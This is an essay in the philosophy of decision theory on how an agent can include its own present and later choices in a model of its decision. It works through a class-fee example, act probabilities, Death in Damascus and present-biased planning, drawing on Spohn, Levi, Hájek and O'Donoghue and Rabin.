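# Modelling one's own future selves in a decision problem, and what the model leaves out

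## Where an agent appears in a model of its own decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the acts open to it, given what it believes and wants. Decision theorists usually model a situation by listing the acts and the ways the world might turn out, with numbers for how likely and how good each outcome is. The agent using the model is also part of the world, and so are the later versions of that agent who will make further choices. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have developed several ways to include these selves in the model, but they disagree about whether all the selves belong there.

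An ordinary case shows most of the difficulty. Someone is deciding tonight whether to pay a non-refundable fee for a class next week. The money will be well spent if she goes and wasted if she skips. She has skipped classes before, and she won't decide whether to go to this one until the evening of the class.

Someone deciding tonight whether to pay for a class can stand in three relations to a model of her decision. She can be outside it as the chooser, inside it as a present act, because one variable is whether she pays, and inside it as a later self, because another is whether she goes. Whether she goes is the difficult variable because, tonight, it is partly something she can only forecast, like the weather, and partly something she can simply do, like paying the fee.

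### Probabilities, graphs and utilities

Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, defines a probabilistic model as an encoding of information from which one can compute the probability of every sentence in a given language. The simplest encoding is a table. For three yes-or-no facts, it has eight rows, one for each combination, with probabilities that add up to 1. A random variable is a quantity or question with several possible answers, each with a probability. Pearl's example is the colour of the shoes he will wear tomorrow, which is one of his own future acts. He doesn't comment on this, and a statistician has no need to, but philosophers dispute whether an agent who is still deciding may assign a probability to what she will do.

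Tables become unmanageable quickly, since *n* yes-or-no variables need 2ⁿ rows. A causal graph is the standard economy. Each variable is a node, an arrow from one node to another means that the one directly influences the other, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Once the values of the parents are known, nothing else that comes earlier helps to predict the variable, so the whole table reduces to a product of small terms, one for each node:

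P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A graph together with probabilities that factor in this way is a Bayesian network. Statisticians sometimes use these networks without reading them causally, but decision theorists need the causal reading because they want to know what an act would bring about. In Pearl's standard example, the season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether the pavement is slippery. The season affects slipperiness only through the nodes in between.

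The fee fits into a smaller graph with three nodes: how keen she is on the class, whether she pays, and whether she goes. Suppose her keenness influences both paying and going, and she cannot go without paying. The arrows then run from keenness to paying, from keenness to going, and from paying to going. Paying and going are action nodes, variables whose values are acts the agent can perform. The probabilities can be one person's degrees of belief instead of frequencies, as in the philosopher Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). The graph then records what that person thinks causes what.

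The last piece is expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the fee it comes to:

EU(pay) = P(go if pay) × U(pay and go) + P(skip if pay) × U(pay and skip)

She compares the result with the utility of keeping the money and staying at home. That result depends heavily on what "if" means in this formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed while he varies the act. Decision theorists agree that the probabilities must be allowed to depend on the act, but they disagree about what kind of dependence counts.

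### Learning that one has paid, and paying

Conditioning on a fact means supposing that one has learned it and revising every other probability to match, so that P(A | B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism alone. In Pearl's sprinkler example, someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither.

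The calculation for an intervention is simple. One deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, strikes out the term for the probability of the sprinkler given the season, sets the sprinkler to "on" wherever else it occurs, and keeps all the other terms as they were:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet)

Truncation treats an agent's act as set from outside the model by deleting all arrows into the action node. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" and illustrates it with a gas grill. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the kerosene determines the flame's height, which no longer indicates the position of the gas knob. The new flame changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the knob, because an intervention affects only what lies further along the arrows.

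For the fee, the two procedures give two different answers to the question of how likely she is to go if she pays. Let *k* run over the possible degrees of keenness:

Conditioning: P(go | pay) = Σₖ P(k | pay) × P(go | k, pay)

Intervening: P(go | do(pay)) = Σₖ P(k) × P(go | k, pay)

The terms on the right are the same, and only the weights differ. Conditioning treats her payment as a sign that she is keen, so it gives more weight to the keener possibilities, and if keen people attend more often, the probability that she goes rises. Intervention keeps the weights she had before she considered paying. The two probabilities differ only because conditioning counts her payment as evidence about herself.

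Evidential decision theory ranks acts by expected utility computed with ordinary conditional probabilities, as in the line for conditioning. An act's expected utility is therefore higher if the act is a sign of a good outcome, whether or not it helps produce one. Causal decision theory instead uses probabilities for what each act would bring about, as in the line for intervening, so a correlation between an act and something the act does not influence has no effect on the act's expected utility.

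Evidential and causal decision theory agree on most problems. They disagree in cases like one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which two people who think exactly alike, and know it, must each decide in isolation whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so causal decision theory favours refusing. But each person's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too, so evidential decision theory favours cooperating.

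The person with the fee could be in a mild version of this situation if she did not know how keen she was. If she did know, P(k | pay) would equal P(k), since both would be 1 for her actual degree of keenness and 0 for any other, and the two lines would give the same number. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells used this point to defend evidential decision theory, arguing that an agent who knows the beliefs and desires that will lead to her act learns nothing further from the act. His critics, including David Lewis, replied that some agents lack that self-knowledge and still need advice. The dispute between the two theories is therefore partly about how much an agent can know about herself.

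Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that causal decision theory be understood as treating one's own act as an intervention, and Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends their proposal. Other causal decision theorists do without it. Lewis, for example, averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. The clearest reason to doubt that one's own act is an intervention comes from an example by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. People in an experiment take some substance because the experimenter pays them to, so their taking it is no evidence that they care more about their health than anyone in the control group. The act is an intervention because the payment that causes it is independent of the other causes in the graph. But nobody is paying the person at her kitchen table to sign up for the class, and her keenness is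 among the causes of what she will do.

Truncating the graph then involves pretending, as some of its defenders accept. The encyclopedia attributes to Hitchcock's earlier work the view that an agent should pretend that her act is free of causal influence. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, look for a firmer justification. They start with models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, with no further causal assumptions, and seek conditions, mostly of symmetry, that would entitle a careful decision maker to identify an action with an intervention. That they found this question worth asking in 2025 suggests that the usual practice is based more on convenience than on proof.

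### Outside the world or part of it

The pretence comes naturally because the classical picture of an agent puts it outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and never has to think about himself. He is a decoupled agent, one whose model covers its environment but not itself (the paper's word is "dualistic"). The paper's formal example of such an agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner, which considers all computable environments and picks the act with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could never be part of any environment it considers. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is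 an embedded agent, which means she has no clean channels for input and output, is smaller than her environment, can reason about herself and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Her choice of act is one more fact about the world she is modelling. The person with the fee is in Emmy's position, but most textbook models describe an agent in Alexei's.

### Why the usual model leaves the agent out

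A reflexive model is a model of a decision problem that includes the agent's own deciding, now or later. The term comes from Spohn, who contrasts reflexive models with basic decision models. A basic model "does not contain the agent himself" and represents only what he is deliberating about. It has action nodes, nodes for everything else that may happen, a utility for each course of events, and a separate set of probabilities for each course of action the agent might take, but no probabilities for the actions themselves.

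Spohn's reason for the omission is that a model of a decision should contain only what bears on the decision, and an agent's belief that she will act on her intention does not. She forms the intention out of her beliefs and desires. She may well then believe that she will act on it, but that belief comes too late to have helped form the intention. This is also why action nodes have no parents. For keenness to be a parent of paying, the model would need a probability of paying given each degree of keenness, and a basic model excludes such probabilities. Truncation also leaves action nodes without parents. Spohn describes it as an observer, who had been predicting the act like any other event, gaining the power to set it at will and cutting off its previous causes.

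Leaving the agent out of the model is harmless for many decisions. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs a node for rain, but not one for her own mind. Much of classical decision theory also kept to problems in which the omission could do little harm. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding text of the field, covers only decisions in which the options do not affect the probabilities of the states.

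The class next week is harder to model, because the model has to represent a later act. If it treats going as an action node, like paying, then the best course of action is to pay and go, provided that she would enjoy the class enough to justify the fee. Spohn calls a rule that picks whole courses of action naive, since an agent need only choose the first act now and can decide on the rest later. She may not even be able to choose the rest now. On a common view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent directly controls only what she can adopt at will and at once, and she carries out a sequence of choices only by making each one when its time comes. On this view, she directly controls whether she pays tonight but not whether she goes next week.

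The model could instead treat her going to class as a chance event, like rain, with a probability taken from her record. This accounts for her record but leaves out that she will decide next week whether to go. If she has missed one class in three, the probability is the same whether the bus didn't come or she preferred to stay on the sofa, but the two cases differ greatly in how much control she has over going next week.

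A model can leave out information about the agent, such as her keenness, her record of skipping, or what her paying tonight would reveal about her. It can also leave out her control over what she will do. A basic model in which paying and going are both action nodes keeps her control, and even exaggerates it, but leaves out the information. The forecast from her record keeps some of the information but leaves out her control. A reflexive model is meant to keep both by giving the state of mind that produces an act its own node, separate from the act.

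An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so any model it holds must leave something out. Some omissions are harmless. If she already knows how keen she is, she loses nothing by cutting the arrow from keenness to paying, and if the fee is trivial, she will pay on almost any estimate of how likely she is to go. An omission does damage when it reverses her ranking of paying and not paying. The question is which losses of information or control can do that.

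## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts

The person deciding tonight whether to pay for a class has friends who have seen her face this choice before, and they put the chance that she will sign up at about one in three. It is less clear whether she can assign a probability herself while she is still deciding. An act probability is the probability an agent assigns to performing an act herself. A basic decision model does not include act probabilities, but a reflexive model seems to require them. Philosophers disagree about whether she can have them, whether having them would be rational, and whether they could be useful to her.

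### No probabilities for acts

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gave the exclusion its strictest form. An adequate decision model, he wrote, "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". The only exceptions are trivial, such as the probability of 1 that an act has given itself. An act here is whatever the model treats as wholly under the agent's control. Walking across town is an act if the model leaves out possible hindrances. If the model divides the walk into steps, it is no longer an act, because the agent can then have a probability of arriving given the steps so far.

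His main argument has three premises:

1. An agent ranks her options by what she believes each would lead to and how much she would like those results.
2. Her probability of taking an option does not affect that ranking.
3. A decision model should contain only the beliefs and desires that show up in her choices and preferences.

Act probabilities therefore don't belong in the model. The formula for the expected utility of paying the fee is consistent with this, since it includes the probability that she goes if she pays but not the probability that she pays.

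The exclusion reaches further than it first appears to. Suppose she thinks she has a 0.6 chance of going to the class if she pays and no chance if she doesn't. If she also had an unconditional probability of 0.3 for going, anyone could work out her probability of paying:

P(pay) = [P(go) − P(go | not pay)] / [P(go | pay) − P(go | not pay)] = (0.3 − 0) / (0.6 − 0) = 0.5

Spohn accepts that a model without act probabilities cannot contain unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on the agent's acts. She can keep the 0.6, which is the number she needs tonight, but she has to give up the 0.3.

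Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), thinks that the exclusion spreads absurdly far. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then the exclusion also bars him from assigning a probability to her worrying. He also objects that the probabilities would come and go. Someone can reasonably assign a probability today to what she will eat next Tuesday. On the strict view, she loses it when she starts to deliberate and has one again when she has decided, although starting to deliberate has taught her nothing that would justify the loss.

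Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), makes a similar point against the claim that act probabilities are idle, meaning that they play no part in a choice. He argues that even idle probabilities would do no harm, and that an agent would need a reason to discard them. He also doubts that they are idle, because an agent who thinks she is very unlikely to take some unattractive option can sensibly spend little time considering it. Hájek, following the philosopher Edward Elliott, adds that a state of mind can exist without playing any part in a choice. In Savage's theory, for example, an agent's feelings about events outside her control make no difference to what she should do, yet people do prefer sunshine to rain.

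These replies count against the view that a deliberating agent has no act probabilities. They are much weaker against Spohn's premise that such probabilities don't affect the ranking of options. In a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he says that his main point was always parsimony, since a prediction that merely follows from the decision adds nothing to it. To refute him on this point, one needs a decision problem in which the ranking changes with the act probability. The usual candidate is Death in Damascus, which is discussed last because the other arguments affect how one reads it.

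### Betting on oneself

Spohn's other argument uses bets. A standard way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the most she would pay for a bet on it. If she would pay up to 90 for a bet that pays 200 if the event happens, her probability is 90/200, or 0.45. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, at least while the sums are small.

Bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Suppose that she would rather not sign up for the class, by 2 units of utility. Give signing up a value of 0 and staying out a value of 2. A friend now offers her a bet that she will sign up, with a net gain of 3 if she does. She can buy the bet, sign up and finish with 3, which beats the 2 she would get by declining the bet and staying out. So she takes the bet and signs up, however unlikely she thought it a minute ago that she would. Changing the terms of the bet brings out what her willingness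 depends on:

| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Buy and sign up | Decline and stay out | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 97 | 100 | 0.97 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

She buys one bet at a ratio of 0.67 and refuses another at the same ratio, so no single ratio expresses her attitude. She also pays 97 for a bet that a friend would buy for at most 10 if he thought there was a one-in-ten chance of her signing up. Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for signing up. If having a probability requires having a betting rate, she has no probability for it either.

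Rabinowicz attacks the premise that only the net gain matters. The calculation assumes she is certain to sign up once she has bought the bet, but buying a bet on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. If she sees a one-in-ten chance that she will back out, the bet priced at 97 is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (2 − 97) = −6.8 to her, so she should not buy it. The bet priced at 6 is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (2 − 6) = 2.3, which is better than 2. The price matters as soon as she has any doubt about what she will do. Spohn could insist that she has none, but many who deny that an agent can predict her choice deny that she can have this kind of certainty.

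Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. The offer of a bet gives her a new motive, which changes how likely she is to sign up, so her response cannot reveal a probability that she had before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this and grants that an agent has no betting rates for the options in front of her, but he rejects the premise that probabilities are betting rates. Hájek rejects it too, with an example that involves no choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake until dawn. He still has that confidence when no bet is offered, but a bet measures it badly because it interferes with his sleep.

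I think that is enough to defeat the betting argument as a proof that act probabilities don't exist. Rabinowicz also describes a less intrusive way to measure them. The agent agrees to a price and a prize for a bet on her own act without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If her act probability is 0.3 and the prize is 10, the bet is worth 3 to her. At a price of 4 she would expect to lose 1 as the buyer, and at a price of 2 she would expect to lose 1 as the seller. She avoids an expected loss on either side only at a price of 3, so the price she accepts shows her probability without giving her a reason to act either way. The method requires her to judge the deal by its worse side and to have no idea which side she will get, and Rabinowicz concedes that hardly anyone is ever in that position.

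### Deliberation crowds out prediction

The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Under it Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent cannot give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she cannot give them any probability at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adjusts the weak thesis slightly and uses it to argue for the strong one:

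1. An agent can choose only among options that, for all she believes, she might take.
2. If she has probabilities for her options, and these probabilities fix the prices at which she would bet, she must be certain that she will take one of the best options.
3. If she is certain of this, nothing worse is available to her, by the first premise.
4. Principles of rational choice then have nothing to rule out.
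5. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule something out.

A deliberating agent should not have probabilities for her own acts if those probabilities are betting rates, because she would then have to be certain of choosing well. Suppose that option *a* is worth 2 to her and *b* is worth 0, and that someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she does *a*, at a price of 10. If she takes the bet and does *a*, she gets her 10 back and finishes with 2, the same as if she had declined the bet and done *a*. She loses nothing by paying the full prize, so her betting rate for *a* is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she must be certain that she will do *a*.

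Rabinowicz objects that the agent is willing to pay this price only for the combination of betting on *a* and doing *a*. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent unsure whether she will do *a* would be foolish to pay 10 for a bet that can return at most 10. Levi replies that she cannot have this doubt, because betting on *a* and doing *a* is one of her options, and an option is something she is sure to carry out if she chooses it. If she considers the bet on its own, she does so as someone who is not deliberating, and Levi allows such a person to make predictions.

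But if Levi is right about this, she pays 10 because she can make sure of winning, so the price shows her control and not her beliefs. Levi more or less agrees. He writes that the argument was always conditional on equating probabilities with betting rates, and that someone could assign probabilities to her acts while deliberating, though these would be a "useless epiphenomenon". By 2007, then, his position was close to Spohn's argument from idleness and relied less on the bets.

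Hájek also objects to several other steps. A rational agent need not be certain that she is rational, since her evidence for it is never conclusive. Even if she were certain that she would take one of the best options, she might not yet have worked out which ones they are, and that may be why she is still deliberating. He also thinks that Levi uses "available" in a strange sense, since someone certain that he will order the red wine is still able to order the white.

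### Evidence and authority

The philosopher Huw Price, as Hájek reports him, gives a different argument, that from an agent's own point of view there is no evidence about how she will choose. Her friends can cite her record, but she cannot settle whether to sign up by looking up how often she has signed up before. Hájek thinks she has more evidence than her friends do, because she has her record too and can also notice which way she is leaning. It would therefore be odd if they could assign a probability to her choice and she could not.

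The philosopher James Joyce, replying to Levi in 2002, accepts much of Price's picture but not his conclusion. Like Rabinowicz and Hájek, he thinks Levi's argument rests on a faulty account of how to measure belief. He concedes that beliefs about one's own acts do nothing to justify those acts, but he thinks any plausible account of agency has to include such beliefs. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) adds that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the causes of the act that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. If she decides to sign up, the one-in-three figure from her record stops being a good guide to what she will do, because she now knows her decision, which the record did not include.

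Yang Liu and Huw Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), argue that Joyce's disagreement with Levi's side is largely about words. If we define a credence, or degree of belief, through bets, as Frank Ramsey did, then a deliberating agent has no credence for her act, but we can trivially extend the definition so that she does. They therefore keep the premise that Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek reject, but as a choice of definition. I think they are right about a good part of the debate. All sides agree that her opinion about what she will do isn't an ordinary forecast while the decision is still hers to make. But whether that opinion can change which act is best is not a question of definition.

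A further question is how a deliberating agent may use evidence about herself, whatever one calls the resulting state of mind. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova replies to Hájek that he has refuted some bad arguments but missed the most plausible version of the view he opposes, which concerns whether such an agent can rationally take account of evidence about what she is likely to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), in the Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society, argues that a decision gives someone a view of her future, as a prediction does, but one that rests on her reasons for acting and not on evidence of what is likely. It describes a volunteer with a brain chip through which neuroscientists can control what she thinks and does. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She can predict the walk on that evidence without having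 considered whether to take one.

If the person considering the fee reasons that she probably won't sign up, and therefore doesn't, she has let her record settle a choice she should have made by weighing her reasons. But she can legitimately reason that the fee may be wasted because she has often skipped classes, since she is then using her record to predict a later act.

### Acts now and acts later

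Levi allows an agent to predict her own future choices just as she predicts other people's, and restricts the slogan to the options she is choosing among now. In 1977 Spohn discussed the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter", and denied that it expressed a probability for an act. He took it to mean that he was unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, for instance because the temperature had risen above 20 degrees or someone had offered him a thousand marks. He thought the remark would be out of place once he was deciding whether to wear the shorts. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seemed willing in 1978 to deny probabilities to future acts as well, but by 1999 had come to allow them. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, likewise concludes that the principle is better applied to acts an agent can perform now,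 including those that extend into the future, than to acts she can perform only later.

An agent who could not predict its own later acts would be unable to evaluate some of its present options. Rabinowicz describes a game in which the first player can stop at once, leaving both players with 9, or continue. If he continues, the second player can stop, leaving both with nothing, or hand the move back. The first player can then collect 10 for each of them or leave both with nothing. Continuing is sensible only if he expects himself to collect the 10 at the end and expects the second player to expect it too. If he may not predict his own last move, he cannot compare continuing with the safe 9.

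In his later talk, Spohn generalises the idea behind the shorts example. He says that someone who predicts her own intentional act is tacitly predicting her decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and options at the time, and that her uncertainty about the act always comes with uncertainty about the situation. This account fits many habits. Someone who always cycles to work would take the bus in a snowstorm, so predicting that she will cycle is largely predicting that cycling will seem best to her. Spohn counts most habits as under rational control in this way. He also includes acts done out of anxiety, on the grounds that anxiety makes the feared options look very bad. A habit that persists when she would on reflection prefer something else is harder for the account to explain, because her decision situation no longer predicts the act.

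Weakness of will is harder still. Suppose that once she has paid for the class, there is a 0.9 chance that going will seem the better option when the evening comes. Suppose also that she stays home on a third of the evenings when going seems better, and never goes when it seems worse. If we predict only her decision situation and assume she will act rationally, the probability that she goes is 0.9. If we predict her behaviour, it is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. If the fee is worth paying only when the chance of going is above 0.7, she should pay tonight according to the first figure but not according to the second.

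One could say that on the bad evenings her desires have changed, so that staying on the sofa is best given what she wants then. That preserves Spohn's reading, but it leaves nothing that would count as weakness of will. Spohn himself sets weakness of will aside as a complication to the basic case. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (*Noûs*, 2020) also rejects a general ban on using predictions of one's own acts in deliberation. It argues, though, that what an agent would do if she were fully rational and strong-willed keeps some authority over her even when she isn't. Her probability of 0.6 is a good reason to hesitate over the fee, but it does not show that skipping the class would be fine.

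Present and later acts are also harder to separate than they seem. Whether she goes next week depends on whether she pays tonight. As the calculation with 0.3 and 0.6 showed, an unconditional forecast of going would imply a probability of paying, so even the restricted principle forbids it. She can say how likely she is to go if she pays and how likely if she doesn't, but not how likely she is to go overall. Rabinowicz also mentions a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who cannot tell whether she has faced the same choice before or will face it again. To decide what to do, the driver may need to estimate what she does on the other occasions. She knows that she decides the same way every time, so the estimate also applies to her present choice.

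### Death in Damascus

In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978, a man learns that Death has an appointment with him and must decide whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death is a good predictor of human choices and has already gone to the city where he expects the man to be. If the man finds himself leaning towards Aleppo, he has evidence that Death is there and so a reason to stay in Damascus, but once he leans towards Damascus, the same reasoning favours Aleppo.

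To put numbers on this, suppose that Death predicts correctly nine times in ten whichever city the man chooses. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let *p* be the man's probability of going to Aleppo. His probability that Death is in Aleppo is then:

P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

Causal decision theory, in the version set out in Joyce (2009), *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives each act the utility

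U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what he does. The probability P(K) is unconditional. Nothing the man does now can move Death, so the two hypotheses are that Death is in Aleppo and that Death is in Damascus, and both acts use the same probabilities for them:

U(Aleppo) = P(Death in Damascus) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*

U(Damascus) = P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

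If *p* is 0.6, Damascus has the higher utility, 0.58 to 0.42. If *p* is 0.4, Aleppo has the higher utility by the same margin. The ranking of his options therefore changes with his act probability, which Spohn's premise rules out. The two utilities are equal when 1.6*p* = 0.8, so he has no reason to change his mind only when *p* is one half.

Evidential decision theory ranks the acts differently. His chance of surviving is 0.1 given that he goes to Aleppo and 0.1 given that he stays in Damascus, whatever the value of *p*. Hájek points out that Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory does contain act probabilities, because its definition of P(B | A) divides by P(A). But the theory never uses P(A) to rank anything, and Rabinowicz argues that an agent could have the conditional probabilities without having P(A). In causal decision theory, which Spohn favours, act probabilities do affect the ranking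 here.

Several philosophers have turned the man's vacillation into a theory of deliberation. On Brian Skyrms's 1990 account, as Hájek describes it, an agent starts with some probabilities for her options, calculates their expected utilities, and raises the probability of each option that does better than the status quo. She then recalculates with the new probabilities and repeats the process. As a simple example, suppose the man lowers *p* at each step by a quarter of Damascus's advantage over Aleppo. Starting at 0.8, he moves to 0.68, then to about 0.61 and 0.56, and continues towards one half. He settles down only because he revises his act probabilities gradually. If he jumped each time to complete confidence in whichever city looked better, he would swing between 0 and 1 forever.

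The process leaves him at one half, but he still has to be in one city or the other. Frank Arntzenius (2008) holds that an agent makes a mixed decision just by having such probabilities for his acts when rational deliberation ends. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, requires only that the agent maximise causal expected utility in light of all the available evidence about what his acts are likely to cause. An agent can rationally do this even if he knows that he will regret whatever he does. On Joyce's view, the man should not act on the calculation he made at *p* = 0.8, because he had not yet treated his own leaning as evidence about where Death will be. At one half he has taken that evidence into account, and either city is permissible.

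Levi accepts that calculations like this one need act probabilities, but he argues that a deliberating agent shouldn't have them. He concludes that these stories do not describe proper decision problems and so cannot be used to choose between causal decision theory and its rivals. I find this hard to accept as a response to the man's predicament. The man still has two cities to choose from and a good reason to care which he picks, and Levi's answer doesn't help him choose.

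Spohn has a better way to resist. In his models nothing causes the act, and an act can be evidence only for what it brings about. The man therefore needs a fixed probability that Death is in Aleppo, which his own leanings cannot alter, and he should go wherever Death is less likely to be. This makes the choice simple and removes the vacillation by leaving out what makes the case difficult, which is that his state of mind is evidence of where Death has gone. Spohn later restored that information by adding a separate node for the agent's deciding. Some artificial agents go further and learn a distribution over their own actions.

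Spohn also told Rabinowicz that anyone who appeals to Death in Damascus is expecting decision theory to describe the process of deliberation, a task for which he thought it "entirely inadequate". The objection has some force against Skyrms, because his agents need a rule for how fast to revise their probabilities, and expected utility theory does not supply one. It has less force against the comparison at 0.6 and 0.4, which applies causal decision theory at a single moment rather than describing a process. The theory's advice to the two men differs, although the men differ only in how likely they think they are to leave.

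## Predicting one's later choices instead of choosing them

Many philosophers who bar an agent from predicting the act she is now choosing still let her predict her later choices. The person with the class fee may therefore forecast whether she will go next week, which will help her judge whether the fee is worth paying. But once she treats going as something to forecast, she can no longer treat it as something to decide tonight. Economists have studied this trade-off since 1955, when Robert Strotz asked how someone should plan if her preferences will change just because time passes.

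### Three places for a later self

Strotz's problem arises when the plan that looks best today will not look best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner has learned nothing new. A naive agent picks the plan she likes best now, takes its first step, and assumes that her later selves will do the rest. A sophisticated agent predicts what each later self will want and choose, then picks the best present act given those predictions.

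In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond used the case of someone tempted by an addictive drug to contrast naive and sophisticated choice. She would most like to try the drug and stop, and would rather never start than become addicted, but once she has tried it she will want to continue. If she is naive, she tries it and becomes addicted, whereas if she is sophisticated, she never starts. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if her later self, deciding afresh, would abandon it. A resolute agent tries the drug and stops, as she wanted to at the start, though few people would advise someone to rely on being able to do this.

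Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents can have the same preferences and differ only in how they model a later choice. The naive agent models going to next week's class as an action node, just like paying for it tonight. The sophisticated agent models going as an event, and calculates its probability from the preferences she expects to have next week. The resolute agent also models it as an action node, but the plan she makes tonight determines whether she goes.

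### Four Saturdays

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), give an example small enough to solve by hand. Someone goes to the cinema every Saturday. The next four films get better each week, and she values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. She also has to write a report for work on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The report brings the same reward whenever she writes it, so only the missed film matters. Her weakness is a bias for the present, which makes her count any future cost at half its size, however far off it is. The cost of writing the report in a given week therefore depends on when she looks at it:

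| Seen from | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Friday before | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 4 | – | – | – | 13 |

If she is naive, she expects to stick to whichever plan looks best at the time. On the first Saturday, missing next week's film seems a smaller loss than missing today's (2.5 against 3), so she goes to the cinema and plans to write the report in week 2. In week 2 she puts it off again, because the loss would be 5 that day or 4 the next week. She does the same in week 3, when the losses are 8 and 6.5. On the last Saturday she has to write it, and she misses the film she most wanted to see.

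If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards from the end. In week 3 she would put the report off, since 6.5 is less than 8. In week 2 she would know this, so she would compare 5 today with 6.5 in week 4 and write the report. She can therefore go to the cinema on the first Saturday, knowing that she will write the report a week later.

Someone with no bias would write the report in week 1 and miss only the worst film. The biased agent would do the same if she could bind herself on the Friday before, when all four costs are in the future and she halves them all. But if she could bind herself only on the first Saturday, she would choose week 2, because by then that day's film counts in full. If she is sophisticated, she writes the report in week 2 anyway, so binding herself on the first Saturday would gain her nothing.

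Prediction helps her here because it shows her how much she would lose by delaying, but it can hurt her when she is choosing when to enjoy a pleasure. Suppose that she has a coupon for just one of the four films and counts later pleasures at half. In week 3 she would take the film worth 8, because the one worth 13 would count as only 6.5. In week 2 she would foresee this and take the film worth 5, because 8 a week later would count as 4. So in week 1 the sophisticated agent uses her coupon on the worst film, worth 3, because 5 a week later counts as 2.5. The naive agent expects to wait for the best film, and so holds out until week 3 and sees the one worth 8. If the sophisticated agent could bind herself on the first Saturday, she would choose the film worth 13. Being unable to do so leaves her much worse off, even by the standards of the self who is choosing.

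O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a very small bias can do severe harm of this kind, and only to sophisticated people. Suppose an agent can see one film over thirty Saturdays. The first film is worth 1, each later film is 10 per cent better than the last, and she counts later pleasures at nine-tenths. She therefore always values next week's film at 0.99 of today's. A sophisticated agent predicts that she would give in on the twenty-ninth Saturday, so she would give in on the twenty-eighth, and so on back to the first, when she sees the film worth 1. A naive agent with the same bias waits until the twenty-ninth and sees a film worth about 14.4.

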